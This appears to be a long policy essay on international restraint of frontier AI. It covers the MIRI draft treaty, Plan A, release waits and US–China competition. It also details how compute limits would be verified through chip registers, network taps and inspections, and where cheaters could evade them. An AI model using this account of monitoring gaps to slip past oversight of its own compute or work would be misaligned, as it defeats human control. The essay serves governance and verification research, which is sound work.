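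The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations of Claude led to an AI that nobody could stop, the waits would delay it by 84 days. By the same calculation, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by 12 to 18 months, far more than the two to five months in Lifland's forecasts. Häggström's figures are upper limits because he assumes that all progress stops during each wait, whereas in practice researchers would keep working with older models.

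Häggström also faults Amodei for refusing to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. He argues that a company that thinks it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever others do. One objection is that rivals catch up fast, so one with less careful methods may get there first. This objection is much weaker against a wait of 60 days than against a pause of several years.

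### Is slowing down a gift to China?

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) argues that a country can win in AI by producing the open-weight models everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan endangers both. Tests before release and a duty to withdraw faulty models don't suit open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. China already leads in open-weight models, and Leavy reports three billion downloads of Alibaba's Qwen in six months.

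He has a point that an American company probably could not publish a frontier open-weight model under strict rules. But a law that covers only companies at or near the frontier would leave American developers free to publish weaker models, which could still compete with Chinese models that trail the frontier by several months. Downloads also measure popularity, which can bring China influence abroad without bringing it closer to the frontier.

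Leavy's other worry, about superintelligence, depends on the assumption that whoever builds it first will control it. People who want to slow down mostly doubt this. If they are right, rushing to build it first could be worse for the United States than finishing a few months later with a system it understands. If they are wrong, any delay would be a real disadvantage, but on the figures above a modest one would not by itself give China the lead.

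AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have less to distill and steal.

### Which restraints survive fast catch-up

Fast catch-up rules out plans that need one country to pause for years. On present figures, a lasting American ban would hold back the frontier for about ten months, or perhaps twice that if Chinese companies slowed down once they had nothing left to copy. Fast catch-up also makes it hard for one company to stop alone for long, but the first rivals to overtake it would be American, and a national law can restrain them.

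Even if rivals catch up quickly, one country can easily justify safety tests, outside evaluators and better security, because they take days or weeks and may prevent thefts that would shorten its lead by months. It can also justify waiting periods of 60 to 90 days, since they use only part of the lead. Delaying a release may even preserve the lead, though by itself it gains no time for safety research.

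Slowing American research to around half speed is the hardest case to judge. It could delay dangerous capabilities by a year or more without letting China get far ahead, if American companies keep their advantage in chips and Chinese companies rely on copying as heavily as Parrack's figures imply. If either condition fails, the United States would have to speed up again or persuade China to slow down too.

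## What an agreement would require and how compliance would be checked

The United States and China could slow AI development together only under an agreement that works even if each expects the other to cheat. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a treaty built around a global cap on the compute used to train a model. Two later designs are much more detailed. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would stop development of stronger AI. Plan A, from Lifland's AI Futures Project, would let development continue at a pace both countries set.

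### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI's *Summary* outlines the draft agreement's fifteen articles. An Executive Council would govern the agreement. The United States and China would be the council's first and perhaps only members, and it would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would write detailed rules, keep records and coordinate inspections. Other countries could join the agreement. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might accept inspections without joining, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

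The central rule limits how much compute anyone may use to train a model.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

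Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and because better algorithms would make models trained at the ceiling stronger over time. By outside estimates, OpenAI used more than ten times the ceiling to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars, and people could keep using most of today's AI.

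Governments would enforce the ceiling by controlling chips, which the draft measures in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to keep it in a facility open to inspectors, though they could still use it remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each country would submit a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. A small unregistered cluster would be of little use for breaking the ban, because 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴.

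Countries would have 120 days to find and register their clusters, which looks optimistic even by the draft's own estimates. According to its appendix, authorities would register clusters of 10,000 chips on the first day and clusters of 100 chips by day 100, but would not register clusters of 16 chips until the second year.

A country that broke the rules could face extra monitoring, sanctions or the loss of its chips. As a last resort, other members could sabotage or bomb the facilities involved, and they could do the same in a country that never joined. Members could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but they would have to hand over or disable their large clusters first.

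Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to sign all this at once, so they outline gradual steps. Washington and Beijing would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, and would begin tracking chips at home. Next, they would exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems and announce large training runs in advance. The full agreement would take effect only after they had negotiated limits and tested ways of checking them.

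The paper acknowledges that the agreement would have drawbacks. The world would lose some useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, inspections might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new surveillance powers. The United States would also give up its technological lead. American companies could keep running their existing models, and the ceiling would stop Chinese companies from training new ones on the same scale. But Chinese companies could still do some distillation, since training on a few billion tokens takes less than 10²³ FLOP. The United States would lose more by being unable to use its advantage in chips to build stronger models.

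### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents the group's proposal as a scenario in which the two governments delay superintelligence by ten years, from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the main terms in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them into data centers that both sides can audit. From the early 2030s, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek would train stronger models there, under a capability limit that both countries would raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they would stop at about the level of the most brilliant people and use those models to work on alignment. They would go further only once they were very confident in the results.

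| | MIRI's draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI | Stops, possibly for decades | Continues under a rising ceiling |
| Research on better algorithms | Banned or supervised | Public, but deliberately slowed |
| Chip production | Continues under monitoring, and the council may cap it | Grows quickly under agreed caps |
| Countries outside | Cut off from AI chips | Offered data centers, access to AI and a share of the wealth |

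Plan A lets AI development continue, partly out of doubt that any deal would last. Alexander cites New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, which expired in 2026 after Russia suspended it, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years. If the agreement is likely to collapse within a few decades, both parties need to solve alignment before then, and stronger models could help.

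This reasoning depends on the two countries managing those models well. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's contributors, gives a 95% chance of a great future if they carry out a ten-year version of the plan well. It gives 50% for a ten-year slowdown that relies on harsh compute caps with no exceptions for safety research, and 20% for no slowdown. These are personal guesses, and the 50% doesn't apply directly to MIRI's draft, which allows exceptions for safety tests. But they show how much Plan A depends on detailed regulation, the part it specifies least. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that the plan explains how each country would see the other's chips but not how the two would make decisions. The Plan A team replies that governments would have to work this out case by case, and that they would still do better than with no deal.

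### Clauses that exist because know-how spreads

Both designs go beyond limiting the largest training runs because methods and models spread. Such a limit might be enough if only a few companies could ever build frontier AI.

The compute needed to reach a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, according to a study that Scher and colleagues cite. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement sevenfold by itself. If such research continued, clusters too small to monitor would eventually be enough to train dangerous models. The MIRI draft therefore restricts work on more capable general-purpose AI, on more efficient chips and on ways of making them. It also restricts methods for training one model across many scattered sites, which would let a cheater avoid building a large data center. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain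 unrestricted.

Plan A takes almost the opposite approach to research and makes it public. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes this as a way to find out which methods are frightening and stop using them. A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that openness would spread a breakthrough to everyone, and wanted only vetted American and Chinese researchers to share advanced knowledge. Another commenter replied that both governments would then know about any very efficient method and could use it secretly. Publication would therefore make cheating easier for small groups and hidden projects, while shared secrecy would mainly make it easier for the two governments. Plan A is meant to reduce the danger of publication by getting most of its progress from additional chips, which a hidden project would lack.

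Open-weight models need separate treatment because nobody can recall them once they are released. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many were free to download. Because people will keep running these models, the MIRI draft limits only further training. In Plan A, new frontier models run only in monitored data centers, with outside connections so slow that copying out a model's parameters would take decades. That effectively rules out open-weight releases at the frontier. Chinese companies publish most of the best open-weight models, so they would have to change more than American ones.

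The clauses on countries that stay out have the same purpose. Under MIRI's draft, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to outsiders, and could also stop renting chips to them. Members would need the council's consent even to sell chipmaking equipment to each other. Chips are useful for only a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could supply itself for much longer.

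### How long a breakout would take

An agreement protects its members only if they can discover a violation and stop it before the violator succeeds. In terms of breakout time, the condition is

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time.

Training is the first step of a breakout, and how long it takes depends mainly on the number of chips. The middle column of this table comes from Scher and colleagues. The last column scales their figures up to a training run a hundred times larger.

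| H100-equivalents in use | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years |

Crossing the 10²⁴ line would not by itself be dangerous, since many existing models are far above it. The 10²⁶ in the last column is only an example. The figures don't account for failed experiments, which would slow a cheater down, or for existing models, which would give a cheater a head start.

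The two ways of cheating in the table still differ greatly in speed. A country that openly seized its own registered data centers could finish a very large run in days, so inspectors would have to notice almost immediately. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would take years, so investigators would have much longer to find it. Alexander reports that Plan A's creators expect the two governments to locate 98.5% of existing chips. By their estimate, a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach runaway AI progress.

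Governments could lengthen the breakout time by destroying chips. If the chips and the industry that makes them were gone, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because chips have many harmless uses and they think governments can monitor them.

Plan A would shorten the breakout time by building more chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, quotes an American cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. That is as much as 50,000 data centers of the largest size in the table, and whoever controlled the chips could use them all if the deal collapsed. Plan A could still work, but it would need a very fast response from the early 2030s on.

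### The layers of verification

Inspectors would have to establish that registered chips are doing what their owners claim and that nobody is using unregistered ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone if fully developed, so a cheater would have to defeat all of them.

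The table groups the technical layers together and adds the work of counting chips, finding sites and inspecting them.

| Check | What it can detect | What it exposes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips from the factory | Chips missing from a register | Sales and customer records | Ready to start, with gaps for smuggled chips |
| Finding data centers | Large undeclared sites | Locations and power use | Ready for the largest sites |
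| Monitoring registered chips | Banned training or use | Very little if it works, models and code if it fails | Designs and partial demonstrations |
| Inspectors and embedded evaluators | False reports and hidden equipment | Anything an inspector sees or copies | Ready, but intrusive |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and banned research | Whatever staff know | Ready, with uncertain reliability |
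| National intelligence | Hidden sites, purchases and projects | Potentially any secret | In use, with uncertain reliability |

### Counting chips and finding data centers

A few companies dominate the production of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines needed to print them. Inspectors at these companies could follow new chips from the factory to a registered site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers tracking chips more promising than hunting for hidden data centers.

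Chips that have already left the factory are harder to account for. Manufacturers' sales records would reveal most of them, but Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 H100s, assembled in one place, could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. China also makes some of its own AI chips, so its factories would need inspectors too.

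A data center with 100,000 H100s would be very hard to hide. Each chip uses 700 watts, so together they draw 70 megawatts before cooling. Satellites can detect the power lines, the substations and the heat. A government might disguise the site as an aluminum smelter, which needs similar amounts of power, but an inspector who went inside would immediately recognize the racks and cooling equipment.

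Intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether they could find sites with 1,000, and think finding sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Smaller sites are harder to find, but a cheater using one would also need longer to build a prohibited AI system. The cheater could avoid that delay by linking hundreds of small sites into one training run, which is why the ban on research into training across scattered sites matters so much.

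### Monitoring registered chips

Some of this monitoring needs little new technology. With current algorithms, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one does. Inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones, so that the chips could still run models for customers but not train large ones.

Checks on training wouldn't show what a finished model was being used for. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues saw little danger in the use of existing models because those models didn't seem able to contribute much to AI research. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed today would probably have to restrict how companies use existing models, which is harder to check than training.

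Security features built into chips could eventually give the clearest record of what each chip does. But China and the United States would each have to trust features designed in the other country. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that developing a secure version would take two to five years.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes a five-step process using equipment that engineers could add to existing data centers. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips.

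1. Devices on the cables, called network taps, copy the data passing through them.
2. Each tap turns the data into a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the data changes. Only the fingerprints leave the building.
3. The owner stores the original data.
4. The inspecting country picks fingerprints at random, and the owner feeds the matching data into a sealed computer inside the facility.
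5. That computer confirms the match, reruns the work to see whether it gives the recorded result, and reveals only an answer agreed in advance, such as whether the job broke a rule.

Random checks are powerful because a cheater has to escape every one. If a fraction f of all jobs break the rules and inspectors check n of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If one job in a thousand is illegal, checking 3,000 jobs will catch the cheater 95% of the time. Cankaya expects automated systems to screen millions of jobs a day, so they would soon find even much rarer violations. The calculation assumes that the taps record everything and that the sealed computer recognizes violations. A cheater would therefore concentrate on getting around the taps or disguising illegal work, and guards would have to protect the equipment.

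The rerun in step five is a weak point because the same computation on AI chips often gives slightly different results each time. A reader commenting on the online draft argues that exact repetition would require companies to rebuild and freeze almost all their software, which would slow harmless work too. Engineers have achieved exact repetition for one trained model, but doing so for every job in a data center is far harder. Inspectors could accept near matches instead, though each increase in the tolerance would make cheating easier.

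Engineers have made progress on parts of the system. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data center. Lawfare reports that Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined demonstrated verification software whose code all sides can inspect. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* says researchers have mostly agreed on a minimum design. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* says engineers need governments to tell them which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one kind of rule.

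These methods do not yet form a finished system. In 2025 Baker and colleagues judged that, until researchers made substantial progress, a state could probably get around the technical layers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, describes checks on data centers as possible within a few years of serious effort, and the Plan A team estimates one to two years. At Cankaya's request, the explainer *If you can't trust, then verify* stresses that many pieces still need extensive work.

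A treaty could take effect before monitoring technology was ready, but more chips would have to stay off until it improved. The MIRI draft requires owners to switch off any chips that inspectors can't monitor adequately, and inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power.

### Inspectors, staff and spies

On-site inspectors can do much of what the technical systems would eventually automate. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors with access to hardware, staff and research projects could already make an unapproved training run extremely hard to hide. They might also direct AI agents to search a company's internal data for violations. As a precedent, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations two inspectors in every commercial nuclear power plant.

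The drawback of full access is that an inspector who can read all of a company's code can also pass on its methods, and a rival government would have every reason to ask for them. Anthropic has let in evaluators from METR, but inspectors sent by Beijing would pose a much greater risk of this. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to carry off data or storage devices, but it can't stop them from remembering what they saw. Inspections are supposed to make it safe for the United States to give up its lead, but because it has more secrets to lose, full access could itself shorten that lead.

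Interviews and whistleblowers matter most for detecting restricted research, which may leave no trace in a data center. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and probably only hundreds of them are critical. American and Chinese officials could interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

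Large secret projects are much easier to expose than small ones. Suppose each person in a project has a 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year. By the formula used for random checks, a project with 1,000 people has a 99% chance of being exposed within a year, while one with 50 people has a 22% chance. But a government would choose its most loyal staff and threaten them, so the true chances could be much lower. Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear for this reason. The MIRI draft also allows home governments to sit in on the interviews, which would discourage frightened researchers from talking.

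A country can use its own intelligence services to check compliance without anyone's permission. Spies, satellites and intercepted messages could reveal chip purchases, construction or a group of researchers who had suddenly stopped publishing. In both Iran and North Korea, nuclear inspectors have relied on intelligence from member states. Under the MIRI draft, countries would promise not to interfere with each other's lawful surveillance of compliance, and the United States and China would each run their own investigations. But governments often can't publish their evidence without revealing how they got it, so other members may not be convinced. Intelligence services also wouldn't limit themselves to looking for AI violations.

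### Responding in time

Catching a violation quickly helps little if the response is slow. Under the MIRI draft, a country accused of cheating has five days to explain itself. If the council then orders an inspection, inspectors must get access to the site within 24 hours. Suppose China notices on the first day that an American data center with 100,000 chips has begun a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. These steps could take six of the run's 12 days, even if the council decided immediately.

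The council might never decide, because all its members must consent to an inspection. While the United States and China are the only members, each can veto an inspection of itself. Baker and colleagues point out that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as evidence of a violation. The draft also lets a country act first in an emergency and face the council's review afterward. In practice, the response to cheating by either superpower would depend on what the other was willing to do alone.

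Switching off chips remotely would be faster and much less dangerous than bombing them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the two countries could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters, although their draft doesn't require this. Such switches would give a hostile government an attractive target, and an accidental or malicious shutdown could take down services that millions of people use. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any use of monitoring devices for enforcement, which makes abuse less likely but slows enforcement.

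A fast response also increases the risk of acting on a false alarm. A fingerprint might fail to match because someone cheated, a cosmic ray changed one bit or the checking software produced an error. Cankaya recalls the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction and wants both sides to agree in advance on how to investigate an anomaly. They would also need to test the equipment long enough to know which errors are normal.

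Cheating is unattractive when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the resulting loss, exceeds the expected gain. A government that believed superintelligence would bring it lasting dominance might therefore cheat even if its chance of success were small.

The technical checks would take engineers one to two years to build. If they started only when the United States paused alone, China would probably draw level before the equipment was ready. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in its plan for increasing the American lead, recommends using the existing AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures now.

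## Whether fast diffusion makes an agreement impossible to verify

Governments can enforce an agreement by counting chips and large training runs only while dangerous models take a lot of chips to train. The number of chips needed keeps falling. If it falls far enough, governments could carry out a treaty exactly and still miss projects that are training dangerous models.

### Why counting training runs might fail

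*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists the ways governments could lose the power to restrain AI. Barnett works at MIRI and helped write its draft treaty, so the warning comes from someone who supports an agreement. If better methods let a single consumer graphics chip train a dangerous model, governments could no longer control AI by controlling compute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) argues that better methods could keep improving models even if the world's supply of compute froze, without the models crossing the thresholds that trigger regulation.

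Capable models are also already public. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips are enough to run it. The parameters of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Once someone publishes a dangerous model, it is too late to monitor its training. Even a developer that kept such a model private and then deleted every copy could not prove to other countries that it had done so.

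Developers now get more of their gains from the later stages of training and from letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warns that laws tied to the size of pre-training runs could therefore lose their effect. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. An American executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it focused on the later training of a smaller model. The MIRI draft limits the further training of older models, but not how long people may run them.

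Finally, much of the know-how is in researchers' heads, and some of them might move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

These points also count against an agreement. If methods spread so fast that a pause by one country would be too short to be useful, they may soon reach groups too small for any inspector to find, and then an agreement would not hold either.

### From 8,000 chips to 33

Suppose a dangerous capability takes C FLOP to train today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r every year. After t years it takes

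C / rᵗ FLOP.

An H100 chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second. If it runs at 40% of that rate, it performs about 1.25×10²² FLOP in a year. The H100 is no longer a top chip, but computing power is still usually counted in H100s. The breakout times in the MIRI draft imply more than twice as much computation per chip, which would reduce all the chip counts below by more than half.

A capability might need 10²⁶ FLOP today, or 8,000 H100s running for a year. If the compute required falls threefold a year, then in five years the capability will need about 4×10²³ FLOP, or 33 H100s running for a year. If an agreement slows research so that the compute required falls only 1.5-fold a year, then in five years the capability will need about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, or 1,050 H100s running for a year.

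At 2025 prices, 8,000 H100s cost about $250 million and 33 cost about $1 million. Chips also get cheaper, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) finds that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. If that continued for five years, the $1 million cost would fall to about $140,000, which many small companies could afford. With slower research, the cost would instead be about $4.5 million.

Inspectors would struggle to find even the 8,000 chips needed today if a government hid them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, concludes that undeclared sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody conceals them, and much harder to detect below that. With active concealment, even sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out. Baker and colleagues note that a verification system is only about as good as its weakest part,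 because a sensible cheater would exploit it. The immediate problem is chips missing from the register, since smugglers have probably already brought far more than 8,000 H100s into China.

### How fast compute needs are falling

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that, at that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed about 1,000 two years later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

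Newer estimates are mostly higher. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, studied models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability on the Artificial Analysis index, Scher tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it and measured how fast that amount fell. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year and the median 16-fold. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B appeared 7.5 months after the company's Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is a rate of 40-fold a year.

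The method is noisy, with results for individual capability levels ranging from twofold to 30,000-fold. A critic objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for most of the result. Scher removed both and still got 44-fold and 16-fold, and the critic withdrew that objection. The critic still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks, but forecast a fall of about 13-fold for the following year. Scher's overall guess is 20-fold.

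In February 2026, Anson Ho reviewed the available studies in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He guesses tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines one estimate for running models with three for training them, and gets 2.5-fold.

The table applies these rates to the capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today.

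| Yearly fall in compute needs | Basis | FLOP needed in five years | H100s needed | Years until 16 H100s could do it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Assumed, with research restricted | 1.3×10²⁵ | 1,050 for a year | 15 |
| 2.5-fold | Tadepalli | 1.0×10²⁴ | 82 for a year | 7 |
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 4.1×10²³ | 33 for a year | 6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.0×10²¹ | 1 for a month | 3 |
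| 20-fold | Scher | 3.1×10¹⁹ | 1 for a day | 2 |

The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. If the tenfold estimate is right and the trend continues, that limit would stop working in under three years.

The fastest rates may not continue under an agreement. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, and a tenfold efficiency gain each year would make the later model's methods about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that algorithms alone could account for this, since the two models are fairly similar in design. He thinks better data, including text written by other models, explains much of the gain.

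*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older design. In small experiments with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient, and extrapolating to 10²³ FLOP gives a factor of over 20,000. Much of the measured progress in algorithmic efficiency may therefore come from developers using a few good methods on ever larger machines. If so, a group with few chips would gain less, and so would everyone under an agreement that stopped training runs from growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that for a small fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP, efficiency doubled about every 13 months instead of every eight. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to the Transformer. The experiments behind these figures were tiny, though, and the extrapolation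 covers five orders of magnitude.

The high rates also measure how fast others catch up with a capability that somebody already has. If an agreement stopped development before anyone built a dangerous model, a cheater would have no such model to copy and would therefore progress more slowly, though nobody has measured that slower rate well.

### Whether researchers need compute to find better methods

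One reply to the objection is that researchers need experiments to find better methods, so limiting compute would also slow the fall in compute needs. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tested this on 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the compute used for the paper that introduced each improvement.

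About half of the improvements could have been made with eight H100s or fewer. Nine needed hardly any training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics. The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could perform in 28 hours. The MIRI draft would let anyone do a training run 250 times that size without asking permission.

However, the compute used to develop new methods has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, developing a typical improvement in 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP, which is the draft's ceiling for a single training run. Barnett also counted only published successes, which leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the private work of companies such as OpenAI. On the other hand, researchers short of chips would learn to use them more carefully.

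Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, by a team at the University of Chicago, is more encouraging. It found that the largest advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. Both findings could be true of the Transformer. Its inventors needed little compute, but its advantage grows with scale, so researchers with only small machines would have struggled to see how good it was and missed most of the benefit.

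Limits on compute would probably slow research but would not stop it. Barnett expects that only very tight limits would slow it dramatically, and wants legal limits on research as well.

### Lowering thresholds and restricting research

Governments could also lower the thresholds as methods improve. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could do this immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

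Lowering the monitoring threshold works for a while. If compute needs fall threefold a year, the largest cluster allowed to go unmonitored must also shrink threefold a year to give the same protection. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below a single chip after two and a half years, or after 14 months if compute needs fell tenfold a year. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that monitoring known chips one by one works about as well at any threshold, but that hidden chips get much harder to find as the threshold falls.

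Restricting research would gain more time. In the table above, slowing the fall in compute needs from threefold to 1.5-fold a year means that 16 chips become enough after 15 years instead of six. Barnett thinks any restraint that lasts more than a few months needs some limits on research.

Nobody knows whether such limits could achieve 1.5-fold. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would treat an unapproved method in a medium-sized training run as evidence of banned research. The draft also covers ways of selecting and generating training data, which matters if Ho is right about where progress comes from. But much ordinary work also improves data, so that part of the ban would be harder to enforce than a ban on new model designs. One large discovery could also undo the effect of years of slow progress with little warning.

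AI systems that do research would be a bigger problem, since interviewing human researchers would no longer reveal much. Tadepalli's model asks whether AI progress could speed itself up while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, much as it might under a treaty. It has two conditions. AI must take over research tasks fast enough, and each chip must produce enough additional research as methods improve. The second condition depends on

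growth in efficiency / growth in research effort,

which Tadepalli puts at 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, so progress accelerates. Below 1, it slows down. An estimate of 1.07 with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52 hardly settles the matter.

Both conditions held in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. The model also leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. A treaty would limit both, so runaway progress is probably less likely under a treaty than in the simulations. Still, the risk is another reason for a treaty to restrict how companies use their existing models.

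### How much warning inspectors would get

Inspectors need only catch a violation in time for governments to stop it, but falling compute needs leave them less time.

Suppose a country has hidden 1,000 H100s. With today's methods, they would take eight years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for the same result falls threefold a year and the secret run begins three years into the agreement, the run would take less than four months. If it falls 1.5-fold a year, the run would take two years and four months. An investigation that relies on rumors and purchase records could easily finish too late in the first case, but would have a fair chance of finishing in time in the second.

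More chips also shorten the warning time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause frontier AI while their compute keeps growing. As compute grows, a secret project can reach the frozen frontier faster, leaving the other country less time to respond. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement. In one example, this remains true for 18.9 months. The figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is a good reason for an agreement to limit the growth in chips as well as the size of training runs.

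Baker and colleagues write that the challenge of increasingly efficient compute "may be manageable." That seems right for the first few years, and for longer if research and chip production both slow down.

### Sharing discoveries with the follower

Another reply is that an agreement can survive imperfect checks if the follower has enough to lose by cheating. *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), studies a bargain in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower stays out of the race.

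In the model, two countries decide in each round whether to do research. Research costs money, sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both. The first country to reach some unknown level of knowledge gets "transformative AI" and wins the race. The country that is ahead can give some of its knowledge to the other. Under the bargain, the follower does no research, and the leader passes on one older discovery for each new one it makes, so the gap between them stays the same. If either country breaks the deal, both race from then on.

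Sharing discoveries with the follower would work better than paying it. A leader that got far enough ahead would stop paying, and a follower that received one large payment could take it and keep racing. Shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to the leader to credibly threaten to resume the race.

The size of the gap can decide whether the bargain works. In one example with high stakes, both countries cooperate if the follower is two discoveries behind. A follower only one discovery behind prefers to race because it might win. If the follower is three or more behind, the leader prefers to race because it has little to fear. When ordinary AI research is less profitable, a follower that is far enough behind may give up anyway.

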